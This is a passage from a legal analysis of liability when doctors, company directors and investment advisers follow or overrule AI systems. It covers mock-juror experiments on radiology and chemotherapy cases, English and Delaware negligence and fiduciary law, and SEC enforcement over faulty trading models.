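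The legal part of the prediction is less certain. Many American states protect a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a respectable minority of the profession. Froomkin and colleagues answer that this would not help doctors who simply refuse to modernize, but a court would first have to find that the evidence was settled, and it seldom is. Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, for instance, used hard cases and included no healthy patients, so it could not show that the system raises no more false alarms than doctors do. Even if doctors had a duty to use a machine, overruling it would not always be negligent, and a court should ask why the doctor did so. A jury may not be so careful. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to blame doctors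 who rejected AI advice.

The shortage of training data also looks less inevitable than it did in 2019. Systems like MAI-DxO run on general language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text rather than from cases labeled by specialists. But people wrote most of that text, and the problem could return if medical records came to consist largely of machine drafts. Biopsies and later illness can replace an expert's label, though with a slow-growing tumor it may take years to learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Researchers can also get evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's advice by running trials that assign some patients to another treatment, where that is ethical. Doctors already rely on such trials for the same reason. Pressure on doctors to follow the machine therefore seems much more likely than a permanent loss of medical knowledge.

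### Approval, endorsement and transparency

Berz denies that better average accuracy can create a duty. In her account of English law, a doctor has no duty to use a diagnostic system until several other people have done their part.

The law can't require a doctor to use a system if using it would be negligent, so regulators must first have approved the system as a medical device. Approval mainly concerns safety and technical compliance, so a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, must also have endorsed the system as effective and worth its cost. Finally, doctors must know what the system is for, what data its developers used and where it performs badly.

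Once these conditions hold, Berz reverses the presumption. The doctor should use the system and must explain why if she does not. She might say that it was unavailable, the patient refused, or the patient differed too much from the people it was designed for. Unease or a few bad experiences would not be enough, but evidence of bias in the training data could be.

Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to *follow* a particular output only if the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it. A screen showing only "malignancy risk: 0.72" would not be enough. It might also show that the estimate was based mainly on the lesion's size and growth, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient resembles those in the training data. Even then, the doctor could depart from the recommendation for a good reason.

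Berz's account fits one of Froomkin and colleagues' own examples better than theirs does. Automatic defibrillators became the standard of care for American first responders in 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them, a decade after articles about their clinical use began to appear. Good results mattered, but the endorsement made using the devices a duty. Berz also shows that adopting a system takes more than sending scans to a remote computer, since the NHS lists 29 steps for adoption, 20 of them legally necessary.

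But an endorsement can come too late. If NICE took five years to assess a system that plainly saved lives, Berz's conditions would protect every hospital that waited, as custom would have protected the tugboat's owners. Under *Bolitho*, a court should still be able to ask whether waiting was logical. In its radiologist example, the taskforce mentions effectiveness and cost but not endorsement. This suggests that guidance would be strong evidence of a duty, but that a lack of guidance would not always be a defense.

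The demand for an explanation is harder to defend. Berz argues that a doctor can't reasonably have to obey a recommendation she can't question, and doubts that Hand's formula can work when nobody understands the system. But the formula's *P* is a frequency, and validation can measure it even for an opaque system, just as drug trials can show that a medicine works before anyone knows how. An explanation is useful because it may reveal that the system has missed something about the patient. But if a doctor's duty depended on having an explanation, she could ignore the most accurate system available because a less accurate one came with better explanations. Berz also concedes that explanations and confidence scores sometimes overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

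### Better than which doctor?

Berz also points out that a system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. Suppose radiologists are right 80 percent of the time on average, and about two-thirds of them fall between 75 and 85 percent. If their scores follow a bell curve, a system that is right 82 percent of the time is worse than about a third of them, while one that is right 90 percent of the time is worse than only about 2 percent. The objection is therefore serious when the machine's lead is small but matters much less when it is large.

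A radiologist also needs a way to know that she is one of the exceptions. To show that she is right 85 percent of the time rather than 82, and that the difference is unlikely to be luck, she would need roughly 600 cases with known answers. Few doctors have such a record, and a doctor's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy.

Negligence law gives courts little reason to compare the machine with the individual doctor. Berz explains that courts measure a doctor against an ordinary competent colleague so that they don't have to examine each defendant's abilities. A doctor can't excuse a mistake by proving that she is less able than her colleagues. If she is worse than average, the machine's advantage over her is larger than in the published figures, and her patients have more reason to want her to use it. Exceptional skill can count in a doctor's favor as a reason for overriding the machine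 in a particular case, but she would have to prove it.

Berz also says that a patient must show that the machine's superiority was decisive for this particular patient and doctor, which she thinks is rarely possible. Showing this may be quite easy when the doctor has overridden the machine. If the system marked a bleed, the radiologist dismissed it, and a second scan confirmed the bleed, it is clear what the machine would have contributed. The patient would still have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have helped.

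A patient's negligence claim is harder to prove if nobody used the machine. Clyde & Co warn that she may be unable to reconstruct what result it would have given. Froomkin and colleagues note that most such programs can run again on the same data and give the same result, even when nobody can explain it. She would still need the version that was available at the time. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises hospitals in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to record which version of each tool they use, but a hospital that never bought the system will have no such record.

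### One scan, four outcomes

A man of 60 who takes a blood thinner falls and hits his head. An approved and endorsed system, which is more accurate than the hospital's radiologists, marks a small bleed on his scan. The radiologist reading the scan thinks the spot is a harmless calcium deposit. If it is a bleed, his doctors should stop the blood thinner and keep him in hospital. If it isn't, stopping the drug puts him at risk of a stroke.

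| | The machine is right: he has a bleed | The machine is wrong: he has no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | He gets treatment in time and recovers. Nobody sues. | He stops the drug and has a stroke. He could sue, but would find it hard to prove his case. |
| **She overrules it** | He goes home and the bleed damages his brain. He has his strongest claim. | He goes home and stays well. Nobody sues. |

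Suppose a radiologist overrules the machine and the patient does have a bleed. His lawyers will find the machine's mark in his records, but they still have to show that no responsible body of radiologists would have dismissed it. If she wrote that the same spot appeared on a scan from the year before, she has a good defense even though she was wrong. If she wrote nothing, the court may infer that she had no good reason to dismiss the mark.

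Suppose the radiologist follows the machine and stops the drug, but there is no bleed and the patient has a stroke. He may never learn of the mistake, because a stroke is a known risk of stopping the drug. If he does, she will answer that she relied on an endorsed system for its intended purpose, which Berz regards as reasonable at first sight. But Berz also expects doctors to weigh an output against the other evidence. The patient can therefore cite her own correct opinion, that the scan seemed to show calcium, as evidence that she should have ordered another scan before stopping the drug.

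If the doctor acted reasonably, the patient's claim against her fails. He could instead argue that the hospital chose a poor tool or trained its staff badly, or he could sue the developer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but Clyde & Co doubt that it covers software that is not part of a physical device. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act's definition of a product. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, fears they will bear all the legal responsibility for defective systems.

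### The overrides that no court sees

A doctor can follow or override a machine's advice, and that advice can be right or wrong. Nobody has a reason to sue when the doctor follows correct advice or protects a patient by overriding wrong advice. Courts therefore see a biased sample of doctors' decisions.

The expert in the earlier example disagreed with the machine in 300 of 1,000 cases. She overrode it in 60 of them and was right in 36, which raised the number of correct answers from 900 to 912. Suppose that every mistake harms a patient. Of her 60 overrides, only the 24 wrong ones could lead to lawsuits. A judge who saw only the lawsuits would therefore see none of the overrides she got right.

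She followed the machine in the other 240 disagreements, and it was wrong in 39 of those. So she harmed more patients by wrongly deferring to the machine than by wrongly overruling it. The lawsuits might suggest the opposite, though. Froomkin and colleagues expect bad overrides to attract claims and bad acceptances to be hard to prove. If patients sued over half of the bad overrides and a tenth of the bad acceptances, there would be 12 claims from the overrides and about four from the acceptances. An insurer who learned only from these claims would tell her to stop overruling the machine. If she complied, 12 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong diagnosis.

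Better records would correct some of this bias. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to write down their reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. If they do this whenever they disagree with the machine, and someone later checks which was right, a hospital can count the good overrides as well as the bad ones.

Records also matter in individual lawsuits. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to take noise measurements that the law required, so the court looked more favorably on the worker's evidence. Berz would let judges do the same when a hospital has not kept a system's outputs. But in *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the court refused to hold a missing call log against a defendant who had no duty to keep it. Berz also cites a duty in the EU's AI Act to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that minimum is shorter than the three years an English patient usually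 has to sue.

### Claims in 2025 and 2026

No English or American court appears to have decided whether a doctor was negligent for not using a more accurate diagnostic system, or for overruling one. NHS Resolution says that no judgment has yet clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts.

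NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in a patient's care, according to a September opinion article by Sokol cited in the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* Sokol did not establish that AI had caused the harm. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue NHS bodies far more often than they sue AI developers.

Professional regulators have a few cases too. HSJ (2026) found that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints about their use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026.

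These complaints allege that clinicians used AI inappropriately, not that they refused to use it or wrongly overruled it. They do not yet show the pressure that Froomkin and colleagues predicted. But negligence claims often take years, and most settle without a judgment, so doctors and insurers may change their behavior well before a court rules on the question.

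## How do jurors judge a doctor who overrules a machine?

English and American courts have not yet established how they would treat a doctor who overrules a machine, so researchers have asked people who could sit on a jury. Participants read a short account of a doctor, a machine and an injured patient, with one or two facts changed between groups.

### The chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first such experiment on medical AI, run in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an approved AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version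 the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a high rating means little blame.

The scenario came from the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, who had argued in 2019 that malpractice law favors standard care whatever the machine recommends. On that view, a doctor who receives unusual advice is safest if she ignores it. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. The average ratings were:

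| What the doctor did | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Followed advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Overruled the machine and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Overruled the machine and gave the nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, participants rated a doctor 1.2 points higher on average for following the machine and 0.7 points higher for giving the standard dose. Rejecting a nonstandard recommendation did not protect a doctor. Participants rated a doctor who gave the standard dose against the machine's advice slightly below one who followed the machine and gave five times as much.

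The American ratings came out in the same order in 2023, which Tacconelli and colleagues treat as confirmation. But the effect was smaller, and following the machine now raised ratings by only 0.4 points. The question's wording had changed slightly, so it is hard to tell whether Americans had become less impressed by medical AI. Among the German adults, giving the standard dose affected ratings slightly more than following the machine's advice.

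German courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether a doctor was negligent. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore also asked 248 doctors at four German academic hospitals. These doctors were more lenient than the laypeople and rated a colleague who accepted the nonstandard dose about as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. Many of them may not have known the drug well, which might explain why a fivefold dose of chemotherapy didn't alarm them more. A court would probably appoint a cancer specialist instead.

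The study's design works against doctors who overrule the machine. The patient was harmed in every case, so a doctor who rejected the machine's advice was always wrong in hindsight, while a doctor who followed it had only made the same mistake as the machine. Participants never read about a doctor who saved a patient by overruling a machine, and real jurors seldom hear about one either.

### A missed bleed and the machine's error rate

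Tobia and colleagues did not include a doctor who had no machine, so they could not say whether having one made her legal position worse. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, most of them at Brown University, added that comparison in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 judged one who had missed lung cancer. The researchers divided each set of participants into five groups and asked whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. The figures show how many sided with the patient:

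| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of jurors siding with the patient was almost 17 points higher when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed than when the radiologist had worked alone. If the AI had missed it too, the share was not clearly different from that baseline. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, which would make a radiologist who contradicts it look careless.

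Telling participants the error rate made them much more lenient in the bleed case. In the cancer case the changes were only about six and seven points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

The error rates may have helped the radiologist more than they should have. If half of a system's alarms are false, a marked scan still has an even chance of showing a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses such a mark has had far more warning than one who worked without AI, yet participants blamed the two about equally.

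The 1 percent figure is also easy to misread, because it doesn't show on its own whether the system is accurate. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a useless system that cleared every scan would be wrong about 1 percent of the scans it cleared. Participants may have assumed that the system was accurate and concluded that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

In a real trial, each side would choose the figure that helped it. Suppose a system reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. It finds 95 of the bleeds and raises 95 false alarms. The patient's lawyer can truthfully say that the system is right 99 percent of the time, and the radiologist's lawyer that half its alarms are false. The researchers tested only the kind of figure a defense lawyer would choose. A judge who allows either figure might do better to give the jury all the underlying numbers.

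### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same researchers then kept the machine's answer fixed and changed how the radiologist worked, in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old patient who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags his brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors give him t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and he suffers irreversible brain damage.

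Of the 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, 74.7 percent sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read that she had interpreted the scan first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9 percent did. That is close to the 56.3 percent who blamed a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, which used the same hypothetical case. Reading the scan first without the AI therefore appears to have removed most or all of the extra blame for contradicting it.

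The researchers did not ask participants why. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. The second part doesn't fit this case, because the radiologist who read the scan once overruled the machine. It seems more likely that participants saw two readings as more careful than one, or that they gave the radiologist who read the scan twice credit for forming her own opinion first.

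The preprint acknowledges that the benefit might come from giving an interpretation before seeing the AI's result rather than from reading twice. A third group could have settled this by reading about a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag. If reading twice is what matters, a hospital could let the AI go first and have the radiologist reread only the scans on which she disagrees with it, which would take much less time.

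### From a survey answer to a verdict

The participants in all these experiments answered alone, but jurors deliberate, which could increase the AI's effect on verdicts. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like those in the 2025 study. The chance that more than half of them favor the patient before deliberating is 56 percent if the radiologist used no AI and 92 percent if the AI had found the bleed. If the larger side usually persuades the rest, a 17-point difference between individuals becomes a difference of about 36 points between juries.

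Expert testimony could reduce that difference. Participants read a few paragraphs, while jurors hear specialists on both sides explain the scan and the system over several days. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer calls the 2020 experiment "just one piece" of a complex picture, because liability also depends on experts and on how the jurors interact.

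*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006) describes a more realistic experiment, in which 1,000 Americans eligible for jury service received a filmed malpractice trial. The eight versions of the trial differed in whether the doctor used a scoring system for appendicitis and whether she followed it.

The AI studies cover only one drug dose, one brain bleed and one lung cancer. In none of them did the researchers vary the doctor's reason for overruling the machine, although a good reason helps her in law and would probably help her with a jury too. English judges normally decide negligence claims without a jury, so the German doctors' answers may be a better guide for England than those of American laypeople.

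### What doctors expect

Doctors decide whether to overrule a machine long before a jury hears about it, so their own expectations about liability also matter. In six online focus groups, 18 surgeons, 11 from the European Union and seven from the United States, discussed their liability for using AI. They accepted that the surgeon would be responsible, doubted that manufacturers would be liable, and thought that AI might change the standard of care. The researchers recruited the surgeons through personal and professional contacts, so the group may not be typical.

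*Surgery is Thinking* describes how the standard could change. A surgeon who misreads the patient's anatomy and cuts the bile duct may lose her excuse if a reasonable surgeon would have used an AI system that showed the duct more clearly. But she may also be liable if the system distorts what she sees and she doesn't notice.

Junior doctors seem to worry more about liability than senior ones. *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, an Irish survey, found that 71.1 percent of surgical trainees were moderately to extremely concerned about it, while 64.3 percent of consultants were slightly concerned or not at all. Most people in both groups thought that several parties should share responsibility when AI contributes to a complication. Fear of a lawsuit may make trainees especially reluctant to overrule a machine, although they may also have less reason to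 trust their own judgment.

Radiologists who use these systems every day have a much lower opinion of them than the mock jurors seem to. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who worked with a brain-bleed detector, only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 found its false alarms acceptably infrequent. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may regard one more dismissal as routine, but the jurors will hear only about the real alarm that was dismissed.

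### Agreeing with the machine for safety

A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits can order more tests whenever the machine marks something, because patients seldom sue over a false alarm. Baird points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that unnecessary tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise healthcare costs for everyone.

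A little evidence suggests that radiologists already respond to this incentive. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions with a fake AI system that was deliberately wrong about 12 of them. The researchers said before one session that the AI's results would be kept on file, and before another that they would be deleted. For the eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly called abnormal, the radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up scans 86.0 percent of the time when told the results would be kept and 80.5 percent when told they would be deleted. But the analysis covered only five radiologists, so the difference is about two readings in 40. None of them faced a real lawsuit, so the effect could be larger in a hospital.

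Deleting the machine's results might therefore make radiologists more independent, but it would also destroy evidence that an injured patient needs. A radiologist whose overrides are usually right could no longer show this to a jury.

The incentive to follow the machine is weaker when the doctor must choose between treatments. Tobia and colleagues note that her legal risk depends on both the chance that the patient is harmed and the chance that a jury then blames her. For example, if following the machine gives a 10 percent chance of harm and a jury would blame her in 30 percent of those cases, her overall risk is 3 percent. If overruling it cuts the chance of harm to 4 percent, her risk is only 2.4 percent, even if a jury would blame her in 60 percent of the cases where harm occurs. A doctor with good reason to think the machine is wrong may therefore protect both the patient and herself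 by overruling it.

A doctor may be less willing to overrule a machine if following it fully protects her from liability. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, expect doctors with such protection to rely on AI more, even when its advice seems counterintuitive. This would help patients when the advice is right, but it would also give doctors one less reason to question it.

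Avoiding AI does not necessarily reduce a hospital's legal risk. Suppose its radiologists miss ten bleeds a year without AI, and one person like those in the 2025 study decides each case. The patients would win between five and six cases. Then the hospital buys a system that finds eight of the ten, and the radiologists accept six of its marks and overrule two. They now miss four bleeds, including two that the machine also missed. The patients would win only two or three of these cases, even though jurors blame a radiologist more harshly for wrongly overruling the machine. This assumes that the radiologists don't start missing other bleeds because the system cleared those scans.

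### A second reading for appearance

The *Nature Health* result gives hospitals a reason to have radiologists read each scan before the AI's answer appears. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein presents this as a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability, which each practice must decide for itself. The mock jurors' answers are not evidence of whether reading first also makes diagnoses more accurate.

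A hospital could get the legal benefit of two readings without the medical benefit. A busy radiologist might glance at a scan for three seconds, record "no bleed" and then turn on the AI. The participants read only that the radiologist had interpreted the scan twice, and a jury might hear only that too. But the patient's lawyer could ask for the computer log showing when she opened the scan and when she recorded each opinion. A hasty first reading might then hurt her defense more than having no first reading, because it would suggest that she had done it only for the record.

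## May a fiduciary rely on a machine?

A radiologist who rushes a first reading just to have one on record is using procedure to protect herself. Company directors have even more reason to do this, because American courts look mainly at how a board reached its decision and seldom at whether it was good. The law sets conditions for directors, investment advisers, trustees and lawyers who rely on expert advice, but most of those conditions assume that the advice came from a person.

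### How courts judge a board

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts apply the *business judgment rule*. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with due care, even if it turned out badly, as long as most of them had no conflicting interest. Shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every loss would take too few. A director therefore breaches her duty of care only through gross negligence. Even then, the company's charter can excuse her from paying damages, though it can't do so for disloyalty.

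The directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) lost this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran Trans Union, proposed selling the company for $55 a share, about 45 percent above the market price. The board approved the sale after a two-hour meeting called without notice of its purpose. The directors had no documents, only a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom, who had not read the agreement. Nobody asked how the $55 price was chosen. It was based on whether a buyer could purchase the company with borrowed money and repay the loans from its cash flow, not on an estimate of what the company was worth.

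The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. They were entitled to rely on reports from the company's officers, but the court required "good faith, not blind, reliance". A board that accepted a machine's valuation without asking what the machine had calculated would be making the same mistake, even if the calculation were correct, because it might not be the calculation the board needed.

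A judge may criticize directors who rely carelessly on AI, but they will seldom have to pay damages unless they also acted in bad faith. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of the duty of care. The legislature responded by allowing corporate charters to excuse directors from such payments, as they now do.

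### Is a machine a "person" with "expert competence"?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies to relying on "any other person" if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's "professional or expert competence" and the company chose that person with reasonable care. Directors use this provision when they rely on accountants, lawyers, rating agencies and investment banks, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). Mojica, in *AI In The C-Suite*, asks whether the provision also covers relying on algorithms.

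The competence requirement is easy to apply to a machine. Validation can measure how often a fraud detector errs, whereas directors usually judge an investment bank by its reputation. Choosing with reasonable care also makes sense for software, since a company can compare products and ask for test results on data like its own.

The obstacle is the word "person" in section 141(e). *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) discusses giving an AI agent a director's role, but Delaware could not adopt that idea because section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person". Section 141(e) omits "natural", presumably so that it covers firms as well as individuals. That wording covers an investment bank but not a computer program, which has no legal personality. A director might argue that the relevant person is the company that sold the program, but that company's expertise is in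 building software, and it gave no opinion about the particular merger or loan.

Much therefore depends on how the machine's output reaches the board:

| Source | Would section 141(e) protect a director who relied on it? |
|---|---|
| A ledger produced by the company's accounting software | Probably, because it is a record of the company |
| A valuation that the finance chief made with AI and presented to the board | Yes, if the director relied on it in good faith |
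| An opinion from an investment bank that used AI | Yes, if the company chose the bank carefully and the matter was within its expertise |
| A chatbot's answer to the director's own question | Probably not, because no person gave the opinion |

A director outside section 141(e) loses a complete defense but is not automatically liable. The business judgment rule still presumes that she was informed, and the chatbot's answer can be part of the information she considered.

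Evidence law has nearly the opposite gap. A litigant who offers a machine's opinion without an expert may avoid the strict test in Rule 702, while a director who consults a machine without an expert loses protection. The rule for directors makes some sense, because it rewards them for having a responsible person look at the output first. But an employee who pastes a chatbot's answer into a memo has not vetted it, and the directors may not know where it came from.

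Australian law raises the same difficulty. In a May 2026 lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales explained that Australian directors can delegate their powers only to a person, and that the law protects their reliance on expert advice only if a person gave it (Bell 2026). He added that directors may have to consider whether their advisers are competent at using AI as well as in their own field. He suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they used AI in a report and how they verified the result.

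In *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Goodwin argues that reliance requires a person who is accountable for the advice. Directors can vet and question a human adviser, who has duties of her own and a career to lose. Goodwin therefore recommends that directors test a machine's output and weigh it as one input among several.

Accountability gives an adviser a reason to be careful, and it gives the company someone to sue. Testing a machine can largely replace the incentive, because a measured error rate shows how good the work is whatever the motives behind it, but testing doesn't give the company anyone to sue. The company could negotiate a warranty from the vendor, though. A human adviser may also be less accountable than she appears, because investment banks often make their clients indemnify them.

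### Too little AI, or too much paperwork?

Directors could also be liable for not using AI. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, start from the principle that the rule protects only informed decisions. AI can analyze far more data than people can, so as it becomes cheaper and more accurate, boards that ignore it will find it harder to claim they were informed. German law, which requires directors to act on "appropriate information", could develop in the same direction.

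They limit the duty in two ways. A board may weigh the cost of more information against its value, and AI predictions are useful only where the past is a good guide to the future. Such predictions help little in an unprecedented geopolitical crisis or in hiring executives, where research leaves about 70 percent of the variation in performance unexplained.

The legal prediction still seems premature for Delaware. The *Van Gorkom* court said that the law did not require an outside valuation or an investment bank's opinion that the price was fair. It faulted the directors for not asking their own finance chief obvious questions. If a board can make an informed decision without an investment bank, it can presumably make one without a machine. Bell also thinks a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information, not whether it has consulted everything available.

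Boards may adopt AI for legal protection anyway. After *Van Gorkom*, they routinely bought fairness opinions that the court had not required, and an AI analysis could serve the same purpose. The European Union's AI Act does not regulate boards directly, but it requires documentation, traceability and human oversight of many systems that companies use. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) warns of a similar danger here, that directors will produce the paperwork and stop exercising judgment. Courts defer to directors because directors make the decisions themselves, so if a board merely approves what a system recommends, the business judgment rule protects "abdication".

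This argument is strong for strategic decisions, such as whether to enter a new market, because nobody can measure how often a machine gets those right. It is weaker for narrow tasks on which the machine has tested well. A director who accepts a fraud detector's results because it outperformed the company's staff has still exercised judgment by deciding which source to trust.

Bell doubts that a director who simply adopts a machine's recommendation could use Australia's version of the rule, because the director's belief in the decision must rest on an arguable process of reasoning. But even if she can't follow the system's reasoning, she can have an arguable process of her own: the system was right in 95 percent of similar cases, and she knows of no relevant information that it lacks. She would need evidence for both claims, and a director who typed a question into a chatbot usually doesn't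 have evidence for either.

Two Australian judgments from 2026 suggest how courts may treat directors who rely on AI. In *ASIC v Bekier*, a case about the directors of the casino company Star Entertainment, the Federal Court did not object to directors using AI to get through their board papers, only to their doing so privately, without a policy agreed by the board. In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, two director-shareholders asked ChatGPT how to remove a third. Its advice treated him as an underperforming employee and cited a clause that was not in the company's constitution. The judge observed that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" and found that the two had treated him oppressively.

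Neely (2026) concludes in *AI in the boardroom* that courts care less about whether directors used AI than about whether they can show that they exercised their own judgment, though he concedes that two cases are limited evidence. Neither case involved a system with a good record on the task. The kind of private use that troubled the Federal Court is common. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that boards use AI to summarize papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy.

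### When the machine does the monitoring

Directors also have to monitor the company between decisions. Under *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware board breaches its duty if it makes no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if it sets one up and then consciously ignores it. Because a breach requires bad faith, it violates the duty of loyalty, and the company's charter can't excuse it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued after a company's contaminated ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in the company's business.

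Many companies now use AI to do the monitoring. A bank's model may scan millions of payments for money laundering and send a few hundred to human investigators. If the model misses a criminal, the board gets no warning. Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that directors should not be liable merely because a warning never appeared. But they may be liable if they ignore signs that the AI itself is failing, such as a regulator's inquiry or a whistleblower's complaint about something the AI should have caught.

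A falling number of alerts can be another sign. Suppose a bank's model used to raise 400 alerts a month and now raises 100. The directors can't tell from the alerts whether there is less crime or criminals have learned to avoid the patterns the model detects. Even without understanding the model, they can ask staff to investigate a random sample of the payments it cleared, much as lawyers sample the documents that search software rejects.

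Delaware's courts have not yet said how much of this they expect. In June 2026 Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported that no final Delaware decision had applied *Caremark* to a failure to govern AI. Such decisions will probably remain rare because plaintiffs must prove bad faith, so a board that monitored its AI badly but in good faith would not be liable.

### Investment advisers and faulty models

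American investment advisers owe fiduciary duties under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Some are *robo-advisers*, which ask a customer about her income, goals and attitude to risk, then use a program to choose and manage her investments. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates them. As the law firm Morgan Lewis explains, guidance issued by SEC staff in February 2017 recognizes robo-advisers as fiduciaries. The fiduciary is the firm that runs the program, so the question of whether a machine is a "person" does not arise.

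The guidance suggests how such a firm can meet its duties. The firm should tell clients that an algorithm uses the information they provide to manage their accounts (Willkie, 2017). Its compliance program should include testing and monitoring the code (Dorsey, 2017). If a client rejects the recommended portfolio, the firm should be ready to explain which portfolios suit which goals and levels of risk.

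Two enforcement cases show how regulators respond when a model goes wrong. AXA Rosenberg used a computer model to manage money for institutions. In June 2009 its senior managers learned that a coding error had disabled one of the model's main risk-control components, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*. Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder who had developed the model, told colleagues to keep quiet and not to fix the error immediately, according to charges the SEC brought against him in September 2011. The SEC found that the error affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. In February 2011 three AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to repay the losses, pay a $25 million penalty and hire an independent consultant who understood such models.

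The SEC charged AXA Rosenberg with fraud for hiding the error, not for making it. In January 2025 it went further, saying that Two Sigma, a large New York investment firm, had breached its fiduciary duties by failing for years to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its models. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

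In both cases, the SEC faulted the firm for not properly dealing with a problem it had learned about. The SEC did not need to show that the model predicted worse than a human manager or that nobody could explain it. Even a model that outperformed every human rival would not have excused the firms.

A rule that punished firms only for ignoring known faults would encourage them not to look for any. The guidance on testing and the separate charges against Two Sigma over its compliance and supervision partly address this problem. But both firms settled, so no court decided how much testing an adviser owes its clients.

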